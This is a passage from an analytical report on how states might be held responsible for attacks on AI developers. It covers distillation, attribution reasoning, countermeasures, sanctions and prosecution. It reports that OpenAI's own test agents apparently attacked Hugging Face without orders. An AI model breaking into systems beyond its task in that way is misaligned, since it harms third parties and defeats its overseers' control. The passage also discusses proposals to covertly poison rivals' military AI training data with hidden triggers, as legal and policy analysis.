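| OpenAI on "Data Center Bandwagon", June 2026 | The operators probably worked for a contractor with provincial government clients | Evidence that a client ordered or controlled the posts |
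| OpenAI on "Tech and Tariffs", June 2026 | The accounts probably supported the Communist Party's interests | The operators' employer, and its link to the state |
| US Justice Department on a Nanjing company, August 2026 | The hackers were state-sponsored, and the company's clients included state bodies | Evidence that a client ordered or controlled a particular intrusion |
| China's Ministry of State Security on its time centre, October 2025 | The NSA carried out the attack | Proof that it was the NSA |

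#### Why awareness is not enough

The agencies wrote "likely with Chinese government awareness" but did not explain how they know. In Intelligence Community Directive 203, the US standard for intelligence analysis, "likely" means a probability of 55 to 80 percent. If the agencies meant it in that sense, they see a 20 to 45 percent chance that the Chinese government did not know.

Even if the Chinese government certainly knew about the copying, that knowledge would not make it China's own act. The ICJ found that financing, training and equipping the contras did not make the US responsible for everything they did, and knowing about an act is a weaker connection than any of these. The agencies would need evidence such as a ministry's instruction to copy Claude.

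Awareness matters more if the state had a duty to prevent the harm. The commentary gives the example of private individuals who seize an embassy. The host state is not responsible for the seizure itself, but it is responsible for its own inaction if it fails to take all necessary steps to protect the embassy or regain control of it. Governments probably have no comparable duty to stop their companies from breaking a foreign company's terms of use.

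Under Article 11, a state also becomes responsible if it acknowledges private conduct and adopts it as its own. China has not done this. AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called the agencies' claims groundless and distillation "a common practice". That statement defends the practice in general but doesn't accept responsibility for particular campaigns. A company that copies with its government's tolerance may therefore be a proxy in practice, even though the government isn't legally responsible for the copying.

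#### Clients and contractors

A state can also be responsible for acts its central government knew nothing about. Article 4 covers provincial and local bodies, and the commentary cites a ruling that Italy was responsible for a decree by the region of Sicily, despite the region's autonomy. If a Chinese provincial government ordered the posts about data centres, China would be responsible for that order even if nobody in Beijing knew about it. This would not settle whether the posts broke international law.

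The Nanjing case involves a closer link to the state than mere awareness of an attack. The US Justice Department seized internet domains belonging to two hacking platforms and said that Nanjing Xinjiuwei Network Technology ran them. Antena 3, citing Reuters, reports that the company's clients included China's civilian intelligence service, its army and its health ministry. But the client list does not show which client, if any, ordered a particular intrusion. The hackers' targets included the US health department, and an intrusion there could have been for the intelligence service, the health ministry or no client at all.

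### Combining the clues

When there is no direct evidence of an order, an investigator has to combine weaker clues. Bayes' rule shows how much each one should count:

$$\text{odds after the clue} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{\text{chance of the clue if a state directed the attack}}{\text{chance of the clue if no state did}}$$

Before examining any clues, an investigator might estimate, for example, a 30 percent chance that a particular state directed an intrusion at an AI developer, and could base that estimate on the state's record of using proxies. *Honing Cyber Attribution* proposes assessing how prone states are to delegate attacks, partly to correct false positives from technical methods.

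The investigator then learns that the intruders took only research code and ignored customers' payment details, which is twice as likely if a state directed them. Out of 1,000 similar intrusions, 300 would be state-directed. If this pattern appears in 60 percent of those and 30 percent of the rest, it appears in 180 state-directed cases and 210 others. The probability that a state directed this intrusion is now 180 out of 390, or 46 percent.

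Next, the investigator finds that the intruders' employer had recently won a government contract. Suppose that, whatever the intruders took, this is three times as likely under state direction, occurring in 60 percent of the state-directed cases and 20 percent of the others. Then 108 state-directed cases and 42 others remain, and the probability of state direction rises to 72 percent.

A correlated clue adds much less. If a second security company read the same logs and reported that the intruders took only research code, its report would be almost equally likely whether or not a state was involved. With a likelihood ratio of 1.1 instead of 3, the probability rises only from 46 to 49 percent. An investigator who treated the report as a new clue and doubled the odds again would get 63 percent. The agencies' advisory on distillation may be a correlated clue of this kind.

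One X account in the "Tech and Tariffs" operation had also posted images of the Philippine president that accounts in an earlier Chinese operation had shared. OpenAI rightly said this was not enough to connect the two operations conclusively.

The result also depends heavily on the starting estimate.

| Starting estimate | After the stolen-code clue | After the independent contract clue | If the next clue is a correlated report instead |
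|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 40% | 20% |
| 30% | 46% | 72% | 49% |
| 60% | 75% | 90% | 77% |

Two analysts can agree about every piece of evidence and still put the probability that a state was responsible at 40 and 90 percent, because they started with different estimates. Anyone who accuses a state should therefore explain how likely they thought its involvement was before they saw the evidence.

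#### The Hugging Face breach

The calculation can't help if nobody has considered the real culprit. Hugging Face, a US company that hosts AI models and datasets, was attacked from 11 to 13 July 2026 and disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 20 July OpenAI found that its own test agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, had likely carried out the attack, as it reported in *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

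An analyst who had spent the days in between deciding whether to blame a foreign state or a criminal gang would have been wrong either way. Evidence that a gang was not responsible would have made the case against a state look stronger. Investigators of an attack on an AI company should now consider whether another developer's AI agents did it without orders, and should leave some probability for explanations they haven't thought of.

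### China's accusations against the United States

On 19 October 2025, China's Ministry of State Security accused the NSA of attacking the National Time Service Center in Xi'an, which maintains the country's standard time. According to Fortune (2025), the ministry said that the NSA had stolen information from employees' phones in 2022 through flaws in a foreign brand's messaging service, and had also used 42 types of "special cyberattack weapons". The ministry didn't name the brand. It claimed to have "irrefutable evidence" (Paganini, 2025, *China finds “irrefutable evidence” of US NSA cyberattacks on time Authority*).

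The ministry said such an attack could cause power cuts, financial disruption and even failed space launches, according to *Ministry exposes US plot to tamper with Beijing Time* (Cui, 2025), a report by a Chinese state newspaper. Nobody reported any such damage. In August 2026 a foreign ministry spokesman said that the NSA had put in place the means to disrupt the centre and that the US had never responded to the accusation, according to *China rejects US cyber smear* (Feng, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times.

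The accusation is plausible, because the NSA spies on foreign networks and a time centre would be a valuable target. If the ministry is right, the US is responsible, and no test of control is needed because the NSA is a state organ. But finding NSA tools on a network would not prove that the NSA had used them. The Shadow Brokers leak of 2017, which also provided the main clue to the origin of fast16, made many of the agency's tools available to anyone.

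China's claims about a group called NightEagle are more relevant to AI developers. An unnamed security expert told Feng that the group targets leading Chinese organisations in AI, semiconductors and quantum technology, and that researchers have tracked its attacks since 2023. At one organisation, it stole emails from key accounts for almost a year. NightEagle also began attacking sectors that use large models as China's large-model industry grew. The expert said the activity came from the US but didn't name an agency or company, so the accusation is vaguer than the American one against the Nanjing company.

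The Chinese company 360, which sells security services as its American counterparts do, told Feng that it had helped investigate attacks on the 2025 Asian Winter Games in Harbin. It said investigators had found clues pointing to an NSA hacking unit and particular staff.

Some Chinese warnings do not attribute an attack to anyone. In September 2026 the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a growing cyber threat, but he did not claim that anyone had used either model against China (Martin, 2026, *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*).

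### What companies can prove and governments withhold

An AI company can usually prove more about accounts than about the people behind them. It has the login records, payment details and prompts. Sometimes these identify individuals, as when Anthropic matched requests to the public profiles of Moonshot's senior staff. But the company can't tap a ministry's phones or make a Chinese bank reveal who paid a contractor. So when it blames a state, it is usually inferring the state's involvement from the choice of targets, the operators' clients or who benefits politically. The company should save its logs before repairing the affected systems, because repairs may destroy evidence.

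Governments have better ways to find out whether a state gave the order, such as intercepted messages and informants. They often keep this evidence secret because they could lose the source by publishing it. The public therefore sees less of this evidence than of any other kind, although it matters most for establishing state responsibility. A criminal trial can force the government to disclose some of it, but the evidence may not be enough to support the charges. The judge in Linwei Ding's case, for example, found too little evidence for the espionage counts.

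Governments also choose when to publish. The distillation advisory came out on 8 September 2026, weeks before planned talks between Trump and Xi that AP expected to cover AI. The timing gives readers another reason to want the evidence, though it doesn't show that the advisory is wrong. Support from allied governments helps only if they have their own evidence, since allies often share intelligence and may all be relying on one source.

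### Proposals for independent attribution bodies

Some proposals would give the investigation to someone other than the victim or its government. In 2017 Microsoft proposed an independent organisation to investigate state attacks and publish the evidence. It compared this organisation to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. RAND's *Stateless Attribution* (2017) proposed a consortium of independent experts with no government members, so that no state could block a finding.

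Other fields offer mixed precedents for an international attribution body. In 2018 the member states of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons gave it the power to identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria, and it later blamed the Syrian air force for several. But a UN panel that reported on North Korea's evasion of sanctions, including thefts by hacking, ended in 2024 after Russia vetoed its renewal. An attribution body that needed the approval of the US, China and Russia would probably be just as vulnerable to a veto.

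An independent body could help investigate attacks against AI companies, mostly by identifying the accounts and the people who used them. It could examine Anthropic's evidence of fraudulent accounts or X's reasons for tracing a bot farm to China. It would probably learn less about who gave the orders, because intelligence agencies would be unlikely to share intercepted messages with it. Developers would have to trust it with customers' prompts and details of their own defences, so they would need to agree in advance on who could see the data and for how long. If the body also took cases from Chinese developers, such as the alleged NightEagle thefts, Beijing would find it harder to dismiss the body as an American project.

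## Deciding what international law permits in reply

A state commits an internationally wrongful act only if the act is attributable to it and breaches one of its obligations, so proving which state carried out an attack isn't enough to show that the attack was unlawful. South Africa made this point in July 2026 at the UN's permanent forum on cyber security between states, according to the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026), an automatic transcript of the debate. A government's lawyer therefore has to find the rule that the attack broke. If there isn't one, the victim state may reply only in ways that would be lawful anyway.

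### Was it force or an armed attack?

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states to threaten or use force against one another. Article 51 preserves their right to defend themselves if an armed attack occurs. In the Nicaragua case, the International Court of Justice held that only the gravest uses of force count as armed attacks, and that they differ from lesser incidents in their scale and effects. On this view, a state can suffer an unlawful use of force without gaining the right to reply with force.

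States apply the same test to cyber operations by comparing their consequences with those of a conventional attack. ComplexDiscovery's *NATO allies converge on the law of cyber operations* summarises a survey of allies' published positions by CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited research centre in Estonia. These allies all judge an operation by its effects rather than its means, and their usual examples of force are damaged critical infrastructure and downed aircraft. Many would also consider severe economic harm. Unlike most of them, the US treats any use of force as an armed attack, so it claims a right of self-defence sooner. Cuba told the UN that cyber operations lack the physical characteristics of an armed attack.

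Stealing weights falls far short of a use of force, but malware that started a fatal fire in a data centre would probably qualify. An expensive shutdown that hurt nobody is harder to classify. Six months of lost use at a one-gigawatt site would cost about $5 billion by the earlier estimate, which is less than 0.02 percent of US annual output. Even a government that considers economic harm when judging whether force was used would probably treat this as one company's loss rather than a use of force.

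States have also been reluctant to call an operation a use of force. Many lawyers consider Stuxnet one because it destroyed Iranian centrifuges, but no state has said so, according to *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume*, an Articles of War article by the US law professors Gary Corn and Eric Jensen.

### Was it coercive intervention?

A state may not coerce another over matters that each state is free to decide for itself, such as its elections or economic policy. Lawyers call these matters the *domaine réservé*. Under the ICJ's test, interference breaks this rule only if it is coercive and concerns one of these matters.

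New Zealand's delegate told the UN that states agree on the non-intervention rule but agree less on when a cyber operation becomes coercive. On a narrow view, the attacker must be trying to make the other state do something or stop doing it. In 2022 the UK's attorney general, Suella Braverman, took a wider view, that depriving a state of control over a protected matter can be enough.

The choice between these views matters most for secret sabotage. If a developer doesn't know that someone has corrupted its model, neither it nor its government can give in to a demand, so the sabotage would be hard to call coercive on the narrow view. It could be coercive on the wider view, for example if it stopped a government from running its own tax system. It would be harder to argue that a state lost control of a protected matter because a private company's chatbot got worse.

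Copying a company's files does not coerce anyone. Fake accounts that complain about electricity bills probably do not either, because the voters who read them can still make up their own minds. "Data Center Bandwagon" would fail the coercion test even if the Chinese government had ordered every post. A campaign that locked residents out of an online vote on a data centre would be a much stronger case of coercion, because it would interfere with the decision itself.

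### Did it breach sovereignty?

Sovereignty is a state's authority over its own territory. Most NATO allies treat it as a rule, which a cyber operation can breach even without force or coercion. The UK, with some support from the US, treats it as a principle that underlies other rules but can't be breached on its own. *Mapping the Position of States on the Application of Sovereignty in Cyberspace* (Kułaga, 2024) identifies three models, which treat sovereignty as an international authority, only a principle, or more than a principle.

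Most allies that accept a rule would probably find a breach if an operation caused physical damage, injury or death on another state's territory, but not if its effects were negligible. ComplexDiscovery reports that for cases between these extremes, they would consider the scope, scale, impact and severity of each. A corrupted training run is such a case, because the developer may lose weeks of work even though every machine still functions.

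Other governments set a lower threshold for a breach. Costa Rica told the UN that a loss of functionality can be legally significant, and Just Security describes Austria's view of sovereignty as expansive. The African Union goes further in its common position of January 2024, holding that a state acts unlawfully whenever it enters computer systems on another state's territory without permission, however little harm it does. On that view, hacking into a developer's servers to copy its weights would be a breach.

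The UK's position gives British agencies more freedom to enter foreign networks but weakens Britain's claims as a victim. If a foreign state secretly corrupted a training run in London, the UK would have to show force or coercion before it could call the operation unlawful, whereas France could rely on sovereignty alone in a similar case. *Sovereignty in Cyberspace from the Viewpoint of International Law* (2025) describes China and Russia as advocates of strict national control over their digital infrastructure, so if either attacked a foreign developer, it would find it awkward to argue that breaking into another state's infrastructure is harmless.

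### Did the host state fail to stop it?

When investigators can show where an attack came from but not that a state directed it, the state whose territory the attackers used may still have breached a duty of its own. In 1949 the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible after mines damaged British warships in the Corfu Channel, because Albania must have known about the mines and gave no warning. The court said that no state may knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to the rights of other states, which is the basis of the duty of due diligence.

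Most NATO allies consider the duty to act against harmful activity from a state's territory binding in cyberspace, while the UK and the US think it is not yet binding there. The duty requires the host state to make a reasonable effort, even if that effort fails. South Africa told the UN that a state must take reasonable steps once another has notified it of harmful activity from its territory. The victim's government should therefore send the internet addresses and times of the attack as soon as it can, so that the host state can no longer claim ignorance.

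The duty would also apply to American developers' mistakes. If the OpenAI test agents that attacked Hugging Face had instead broken into a French company and continued after the French government complained, France could have asked whether the US government did enough to stop them.

Due diligence is of little use against distillation, because a customer who breaks Anthropic's terms of use wrongs Anthropic rather than the United States.

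### Why espionage is mostly lawful

No treaty generally prohibits espionage between states, and governments that condemn it also practise it. A spy can go to prison under the law of the country where he is caught, but most lawyers find no rule of international law against spying as such. The methods can still break other international rules, for example if an intrusion destroys a server or a diplomat runs the theft from an embassy. CCDCOE's *Scenario 09*, a model case for government lawyers in which hackers go after trade secrets at several technology companies, lists sovereignty and diplomatic law among the issues.

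World trade rules require member governments to protect trade secrets, but mostly within their own legal systems. It is doubtful that the rules forbid governments from stealing secrets abroad.

#### The 2015 US-China commitment

In September 2015 Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping tried to separate commercial theft from ordinary spying. They agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the theft of intellectual property through computer networks to give its companies a competitive advantage. The G20 group of large economies adopted similar language that November. The US-China agreement was a political commitment rather than a treaty, so breaking it is not in itself an internationally wrongful act. By late 2018 US officials were accusing China of breaking the agreement.

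The commitment's wording also leaves gaps for AI. A state that stole a frontier model could claim it wanted the model for its army or intelligence services, and this would be hard to disprove because a bank and a missile designer can use the same weights. The commitment would not clearly cover distillation either. The US agencies said only that the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns, which falls short of knowingly supporting them, and whether a chatbot's answers are the developer's intellectual property is disputed.

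China's complaints mostly fall outside the commitment. If the NSA broke into China's time centre to gather intelligence or prepare for a conflict, it was not trying to help an American company. The alleged NightEagle thefts from Chinese AI organisations would break the commitment only if the US government conducted or knowingly supported them to benefit American companies.

#### The UN norms and the debate in 2026

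UN member states have also endorsed 11 voluntary norms that a group of government experts drafted in 2015. Under these norms, states should not intentionally damage another country's critical infrastructure or knowingly let attackers use their territory for internationally wrongful acts, and should take reasonable steps to protect supply chains. None of the norms bans commercial espionage, so they may protect data centres better than the models inside them. Britain, for example, classified data centres as critical national infrastructure in 2024. A foreign state that disabled one would therefore go against a norm it had endorsed.

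The July 2026 debate did not settle whether these norms should become binding. Russia wanted a treaty that would also require evidence when one state accuses another of a cyberattack, and China called Russia's proposal a good basis for discussion. The US said existing law was adequate and that it would not support language suggesting new obligations were needed, according to United Nations transcripts. Several small states asked for help in applying the law they already had. The forum's working groups were due to meet from 7 to 11 December, according to Global Partners Digital (2026).

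Delegates disagreed about whether all states accept that existing international law applies in cyberspace. The *Australian Statement on International Law* (2026), from Australia's Permanent Mission to the United Nations, says that they do. Venezuela told the same meeting that there was no universal view, and Cuba rejected "automatic" application.

More governments are stating their views. Colombia, Belgium, South Korea and Thailand published national positions in 2025, and Slovenia followed in 2026. The EU (2026) counts over 100 states that have published positions individually or as part of a group. However, the African Union's 55 members and the EU's 27 account for most of that total, and a joint text can leave out whatever its members disagree about. The African Union's position, for example, does not cover countermeasures.

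### Four attacks on an AI developer

The table below applies these questions to four attacks. It assumes that investigators can prove a state directed each attack, except in the due diligence row, which concerns private attackers whom a state failed to stop.

| Question | Stolen weights | Mass distillation | Corrupted training run | Fake-account campaign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Force or armed attack? | No | No | Only if the model's failures caused harm like that of a conventional attack | No |
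| Coercive intervention? | No, because copying forces nobody to do anything | No | Possibly, if it forced a policy change or took control of a protected matter from the state | Probably not, unless it disrupted a vote |
| Breach of sovereignty? | Disputed: yes for the African Union, no for the UK | Probably not, because the requests use a service open to customers | Probably, for states that accept the rule, if the harm is substantial | Probably not |
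| Failure of due diligence? | Possible but disputed | Very unlikely | The strongest case, if the host state knew and did nothing | Unlikely |
| Strongest likely reply | Retorsion (an unfriendly but lawful act), or countermeasures on a wide view of sovereignty | Retorsion | Countermeasures | Public exposure and retorsion |

These answers can change with the method. If the thief also wiped the developer's servers to hide the theft, the damage would make a breach of sovereignty much easier to prove. If a copier took over real customers' computers to send its prompts, those intrusions would raise a sovereignty question that distillation alone does not.

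International law is therefore least useful against theft and distillation, the two operations that would most directly help a rival catch up. The victim's government can still reply in ways that don't depend on proving a breach.

### Protest and retorsion

A protest is easy to make and puts the government's view of the law on record. If the government believes that the theft of model weights breaches sovereignty, it should say so, because customary international law develops from what states do and what they believe the law requires. Silence does not necessarily mean consent, as Brazil reminded the UN, but a protest makes clear that the government does not consent.

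Retorsion covers unfriendly but lawful acts, such as expelling diplomats, refusing visas or ending research cooperation. Most sanctions and export controls are also retorsion, unless they break a treaty. The government does not have to prove that the other state broke the law, or even that it directed the operation. It can therefore use retorsion against distillation, where evidence of state direction is weak and there is probably no breach. The main constraint is political, since the other state can do the same in return.

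### Countermeasures

A countermeasure is an otherwise unlawful act that a wronged state may take to make the wrongdoer stop or repair the harm. The International Law Commission's articles of 2001 set strict conditions:

- The victim may act only against the state that is responsible.
- It must aim to make that state comply with its obligations, and not to punish it.
- It must first ask the other state to comply, announce its decision and offer to negotiate, though it may take urgent steps to protect its rights.
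- Its response must be in proportion to the injury.
- It should choose measures whose effects it can reverse, as far as possible.
- It may not use force or violate fundamental human rights, and it must stop once the other state has complied.

States dispute parts of this list. The UK says it doesn't always have to give notice of a countermeasure. Brazil has questioned whether all of the Commission's rules on countermeasures reflected existing law.

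Suppose a foreign agency has corrupted a training run and the victim's government considers this a breach of sovereignty. The government could demand that the agency stop, pay for the lost computing and reveal what it altered. That disclosure may help the developer more than the money, because it could then remove the tampered data without discarding the whole run. If the other state refused, the government could temporarily disable the servers the agency used, or suspend a trade concession it owes under a treaty. ComplexDiscovery notes that a state may respond to a cyber operation by non-cyber means.

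Countermeasures fit a completed theft less well. The victim could demand that the thief delete the stolen weights and pay compensation, but it could not reliably check that no copy remained. It might therefore keep its countermeasures in place indefinitely, and they would start to look like punishment.

#### The risk of blaming the wrong state

A government that takes countermeasures against the wrong state may itself be responsible for a wrongful act, according to CCDCOE. One standard of proof that it quotes requires the factual claims to be "substantially more likely than not" to be true. This standard has no agreed numerical equivalent, but the 38 percent chance in the earlier attribution example would clearly fall short. The Hugging Face breach shows how easily a government could target the wrong state. If Washington had disabled a foreign agency's servers before OpenAI traced the attack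 to its own agents, the US would have been the only state to act wrongfully.

International law doesn't require an accusing state to publish its evidence. Russia has proposed such a requirement, which would make it harder for a government to act on secret intelligence alone. It would also protect states whose operations investigators can trace only with secret sources.

### The plea of necessity

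Necessity may excuse an otherwise unlawful act if that act is the only way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent danger. The act must not seriously damage an essential interest of another state, and a state that contributed to the danger can't plead necessity. Unlike countermeasures, necessity doesn't require the victim to prove that another state did something wrong, so it may help when nobody knows who is responsible.

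For example, intruders might use a server in a third country to send false temperature readings to a data centre that also runs hospital systems. If the host country could not act in time and patients were in danger, the victim's government could argue that it had to disable the server. Its case would be much weaker if the intruders were only slowing down a training run. The government would struggle to show that losing a month of a developer's lead over its competitors puts an essential interest in grave danger.

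### Can allies take countermeasures?

Under the traditional rule, only the injured state may take countermeasures. *States' Discourse on Third-Party and Collective Countermeasures in Cyberspace*, Delerue's 2025 study of how governments want to change this rule, distinguishes two ideas that governments often confuse. States take third-party countermeasures when the wrongdoer breaches an obligation owed to all states or to a group of them, such as the ban on aggression. They take collective countermeasures when the injured state asks for help, whatever obligation the wrongdoer broke. An attack on an AI developer would usually raise the question of collective countermeasures.

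In 2019 Estonia became the first state to argue publicly for collective countermeasures in cyberspace. By June 2025, only 11 of the 33 states with published positions had commented on countermeasures by uninjured states. Estonia, Ireland and Costa Rica now consider collective countermeasures permissible. France and Canada say current law doesn't allow them, while New Zealand is open to them in limited circumstances. Poland, Austria and Colombia support only third-party countermeasures. The positions of the UK and Denmark are unclear.

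Supporters of collective countermeasures argue that the traditional rule, under which only the victim state may take countermeasures, is unfair to countries with little cyber capability, which may be unable to reply alone. They also point out that states may defend one another against an armed attack. The main precedent against them is the Nicaragua case, where the ICJ said that Nicaragua's alleged support for rebels in neighbouring countries could justify countermeasures only by those countries, not by the US. Delerue notes that the US had used force and that the neighbours had not asked it to act. The court might have decided differently about a peaceful measure taken at a victim's request.

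An obvious weakness of the fairness argument is that the most capable states would gain more occasions to act. A small country's complaint could give the US or China a legal reason to disable systems it already wanted to disable, and the small country might then have little control over what happened next. Canada's position avoids some of this danger by allowing other states to provide technical or legal help while the injured state decides how to respond.

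The dispute would matter if, for example, a foreign state sabotaged the French developer Mistral. On France's own reading of the law, the US could not take countermeasures on France's behalf. The US could still help investigate the sabotage, share intelligence or expel the responsible state's diplomats.

China's published position does not mention countermeasures, and in 2017 its representative urged states to avoid introducing them into cyberspace. China would therefore probably treat an American countermeasure as a new attack, even if the US had met every condition on the list.

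### A company has no right to strike back

The right to take countermeasures belongs to states, not companies. If a Chinese company copied Claude through fake accounts, international law would not entitle Anthropic to break into the company's servers and delete the data. Doing so would probably also be a crime under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which forbids unauthorised access to computers and has no exception for victims who retaliate. Members of Congress have proposed a limited exception more than once, but it has not become law.

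A company can still act on its own systems by closing accounts, limiting usage and preserving evidence, and it can sue. It can also alter its answers to suspected copiers, as the US agencies recommend. This may ruin a copier's training run, but the company hasn't entered anyone else's computer, and the copier chose to use the answers. Hiding malicious code in those answers would be much harder to defend.

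If a government directed a developer to hack a foreign rival, the operation could count as the state's own act under the tests for proxies. An official who wants a company to respond should therefore put the limits on what it may do in writing.

### The case for sabotaging a rival's AI

So far the question has been how a victim may reply. Corn, formerly the senior lawyer at US Cyber Command, and Jensen ask whether the US could lawfully corrupt the data that China uses to develop AI without first suffering an attack. They make the argument at length in *“Attacking” Big Data* (Corn and Jensen, 2023), and Articles of War published a summary.

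China's development of AI is extremely unlikely to count as a use of force or an imminent armed attack, so the US can't justify sabotaging it as self-defence. In most cases that development isn't a prohibited intervention either, so the US usually can't call the sabotage a countermeasure. Without either justification, the sabotage would have to be lawful on its own.

They conclude that international law might permit carefully designed operations, but say that they are not advocating them. In their view, data poisoning would probably not amount to force. Whether it was coercive would depend on the intended result, including whether the US meant to dictate China's actions or deprive China of a protected prerogative. As with espionage, they find no rule that makes sabotage unlawful in itself.

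The argument is reasonably strong on force but weaker on sovereignty, which the summary leaves out although the chapter covers it. Most states with a published position treat sovereignty as a rule, and many of them would probably find a breach if the sabotage cost a Chinese developer months of work. The African Union would object to the intrusion even if it did no damage. Placing bad documents only on public websites would avoid this problem because it would not require an intrusion, but the US would have little control over who collected them.

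#### Covert poisoning of military AI

*Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (Articles of War, 2025), by Major Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer, argues more directly for such operations, proposing that the US corrupt the training data of rivals' military AI in peacetime so that a drone might mistake American vehicles for something else. The legal basis would be Title 50 of the US Code, which requires the president to approve covert action and notify Congress. Conti thinks the most effective way to insert the corrupted data would be through an engineer inside the rival's programme, though this would also be the riskiest.

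Title 50 determines who in the US government may approve an operation. It can't make an operation against China lawful under international law, any more than a Chinese statute could make it lawful to poison an American model. Conti also borrows three principles from the law of war, under which planners would choose military targets, avoid excessive civilian harm and seek a concrete military advantage. Following them would make an operation less dangerous, but they govern how states fight in an armed conflict, not whether a state may sabotage another in peacetime. Conti accepts that they are not binding then, but he does not test his proposal against the UN Charter's ban on force, the rule against intervention or the principle of sovereignty.

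#### Can anyone poison only the intended target?

Both arguments depend on precision. Corn and Jensen write of "carefully crafted" tools, and Conti wants triggers that work only in defined military situations. Articles of War's *Year Ahead 2026* (2026), by Samuel White of the National University of Singapore, explains why such precision may be unrealistic. Civilian and military programmes share and reuse datasets, so bad data meant for a targeting system could end up in a medical one, and it may be impossible to remove completely. That would make poisoning a poor countermeasure, because the state that did it might be unable to undo the harm after the other side complied.

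White argues that the law has a gap because the law of armed conflict applies only once a conflict exists, while poisoning usually happens earlier. He suggests filling it with the Martens Clause, a principle from the laws of war that basic humanity still protects people in cases the treaties don't cover, though he admits that it provides no clear rules. The gap is probably narrower than he implies, because sovereignty and non-intervention already apply in peacetime, though there is no agreement on how they apply to corrupted data.

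If the US government relied on Corn and Jensen's reasoning, it would also have to accept that reasoning from China. A Chinese agency could then design an equally careful operation against the data of OpenAI or Anthropic. The US could protest and expel diplomats, but it would have trouble identifying a breach that justified countermeasures.

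## Using prosecution, sanctions and export controls

A government can use domestic law against theft or copying even when it can't identify a breach of international law. Domestic law applies to people and companies, so prosecutors have to prove a link to a foreign state only if the offence requires one. Sanctions and trade restrictions require less proof than a conviction.

### What each tool requires

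| Tool | What the government must show | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| US economic espionage (18 U.S.C. 1831) | Theft of a trade secret, intending or knowing that it will benefit a foreign government or its agent | Up to 15 years in prison |
| US trade-secret theft (18 U.S.C. 1832) | Theft of a trade secret for someone else's economic benefit, intending or knowing that it will injure the owner | Up to 10 years in prison |
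| US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | Access to a computer without authorisation, or beyond it | Prison or fines, and victims can sue |
| US financial sanctions | Conduct that a statute or presidential order covers, such as hacking that steals trade secrets | Frozen assets and a ban on dealings with Americans |
| US Entity List | A significant risk to US security or foreign policy | A licence requirement for US goods, software and technology |
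| EU cyber sanctions | An actual or attempted cyberattack from outside the EU with a significant effect | Frozen assets and travel bans |
| UK National Security Act 2023, section 2 | Unauthorised taking of a trade secret for a foreign power, or to benefit one | Up to 14 years in prison |

Under US law, information is a trade secret if its owner takes reasonable steps to protect it and it is valuable because competitors don't know it. Closed model weights and unpublished training methods should qualify easily. The link to a foreign government is harder to prove, as the failed espionage counts against Linwei Ding showed. That link is easier to prove under the British offence, because a thief who worked for a foreign power is guilty if he ought reasonably to have known it. The act's definition of a foreign power also includes a governing party, such as the Chinese Communist Party. The same act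 punishes sabotage for a foreign power with up to life in prison.

All 27 EU members must agree before the EU can impose sanctions for a cyberattack. The EU has already used these sanctions against commercial theft. Its first listings, in 2020, included two Chinese men and a Chinese company accused of involvement in break-ins that exposed multinationals' sensitive data. The theft of a French AI model might also qualify, but the regime mainly protects critical infrastructure, essential services and government functions, so lawyers would have to argue that the developer's systems belong to one of these.

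The Entity List has the lowest threshold. Just Security quotes the standard as "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts". A committee of officials from the Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes Treasury departments decides whom to list, without a trial. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) describes a November rule that listed seven companies over the risk that they would divert advanced chips, without finding that any of them had done so.

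### Is distillation a crime?

Reuters wrote in November that distillation "is not illegal", in a report that The Straits Times ran as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. That is true of the technique, but a distillation campaign that uses thousands of false identities might still break the law.

Trade-secret law is hard to apply to distillation because developers sell their models' answers to anyone who pays, and OpenAI's terms have assigned ownership of the answers to the customer. The best precedent for prosecutors is probably *Compulife v. Newman*, a civil case from 2020 in which a competitor had used a program to collect more than 43 million insurance quotes from a public website. The appeals court held that even if no single quote was secret, taking enough of them could amount to stealing the secret database behind them. A distiller could reply that the quotes came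 straight from the database, whereas its student model doesn't contain the teacher's weights.

The statute also treats reverse engineering as a proper way to learn a secret and misrepresentation as an improper one. A distillation campaign through fake accounts arguably involves both. A model's hidden reasoning is a stronger candidate for protection than its ordinary answers, because developers encrypt it and don't sell it.

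Breaching terms of service is not in itself a crime. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police officer had not exceeded his authorised access when he took money to look up a number plate in a database he was entitled to use, partly because a broader reading of the law would criminalise breaches of ordinary computer-use policies. A customer who openly buys access to Claude and trains a rival model on its answers is in a similar position.

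A copier who returns under a false name after a ban is in a worse legal position. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), an appeals court found that a company broke the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act by continuing to use Facebook after Facebook told it to stop and blocked its IP addresses. An article in Just Security argues that the statute may fit distillation campaigns better than trade-secret law does. Prosecutors could also consider wire fraud charges, because the Supreme Court held in 2025 that a fraud victim need not have lost money. They would still have to persuade a court that a model's answers are property.

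Even with a suitable statute, prosecutors may lack evidence. Huxiu's *美国加速立法应对'对抗性蒸馏'* (2026), a Chinese business site's article on the planned US laws, notes how hard it is to prove that particular outputs gave a competitor's model its abilities. Charges based on false accounts avoid this problem, since the prosecutor only has to prove how the copier gained access.

### What Washington had adopted by December 2026

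As of early December, the US does not appear to have punished any company for distillation. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued a policy memorandum on the subject, NSTM-4, on 23 April, according to Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum*. The memorandum created no offence or penalty but, as The Next Web reported, it committed the government to share intelligence about foreign campaigns with US AI companies and to explore ways to hold the perpetrators accountable.

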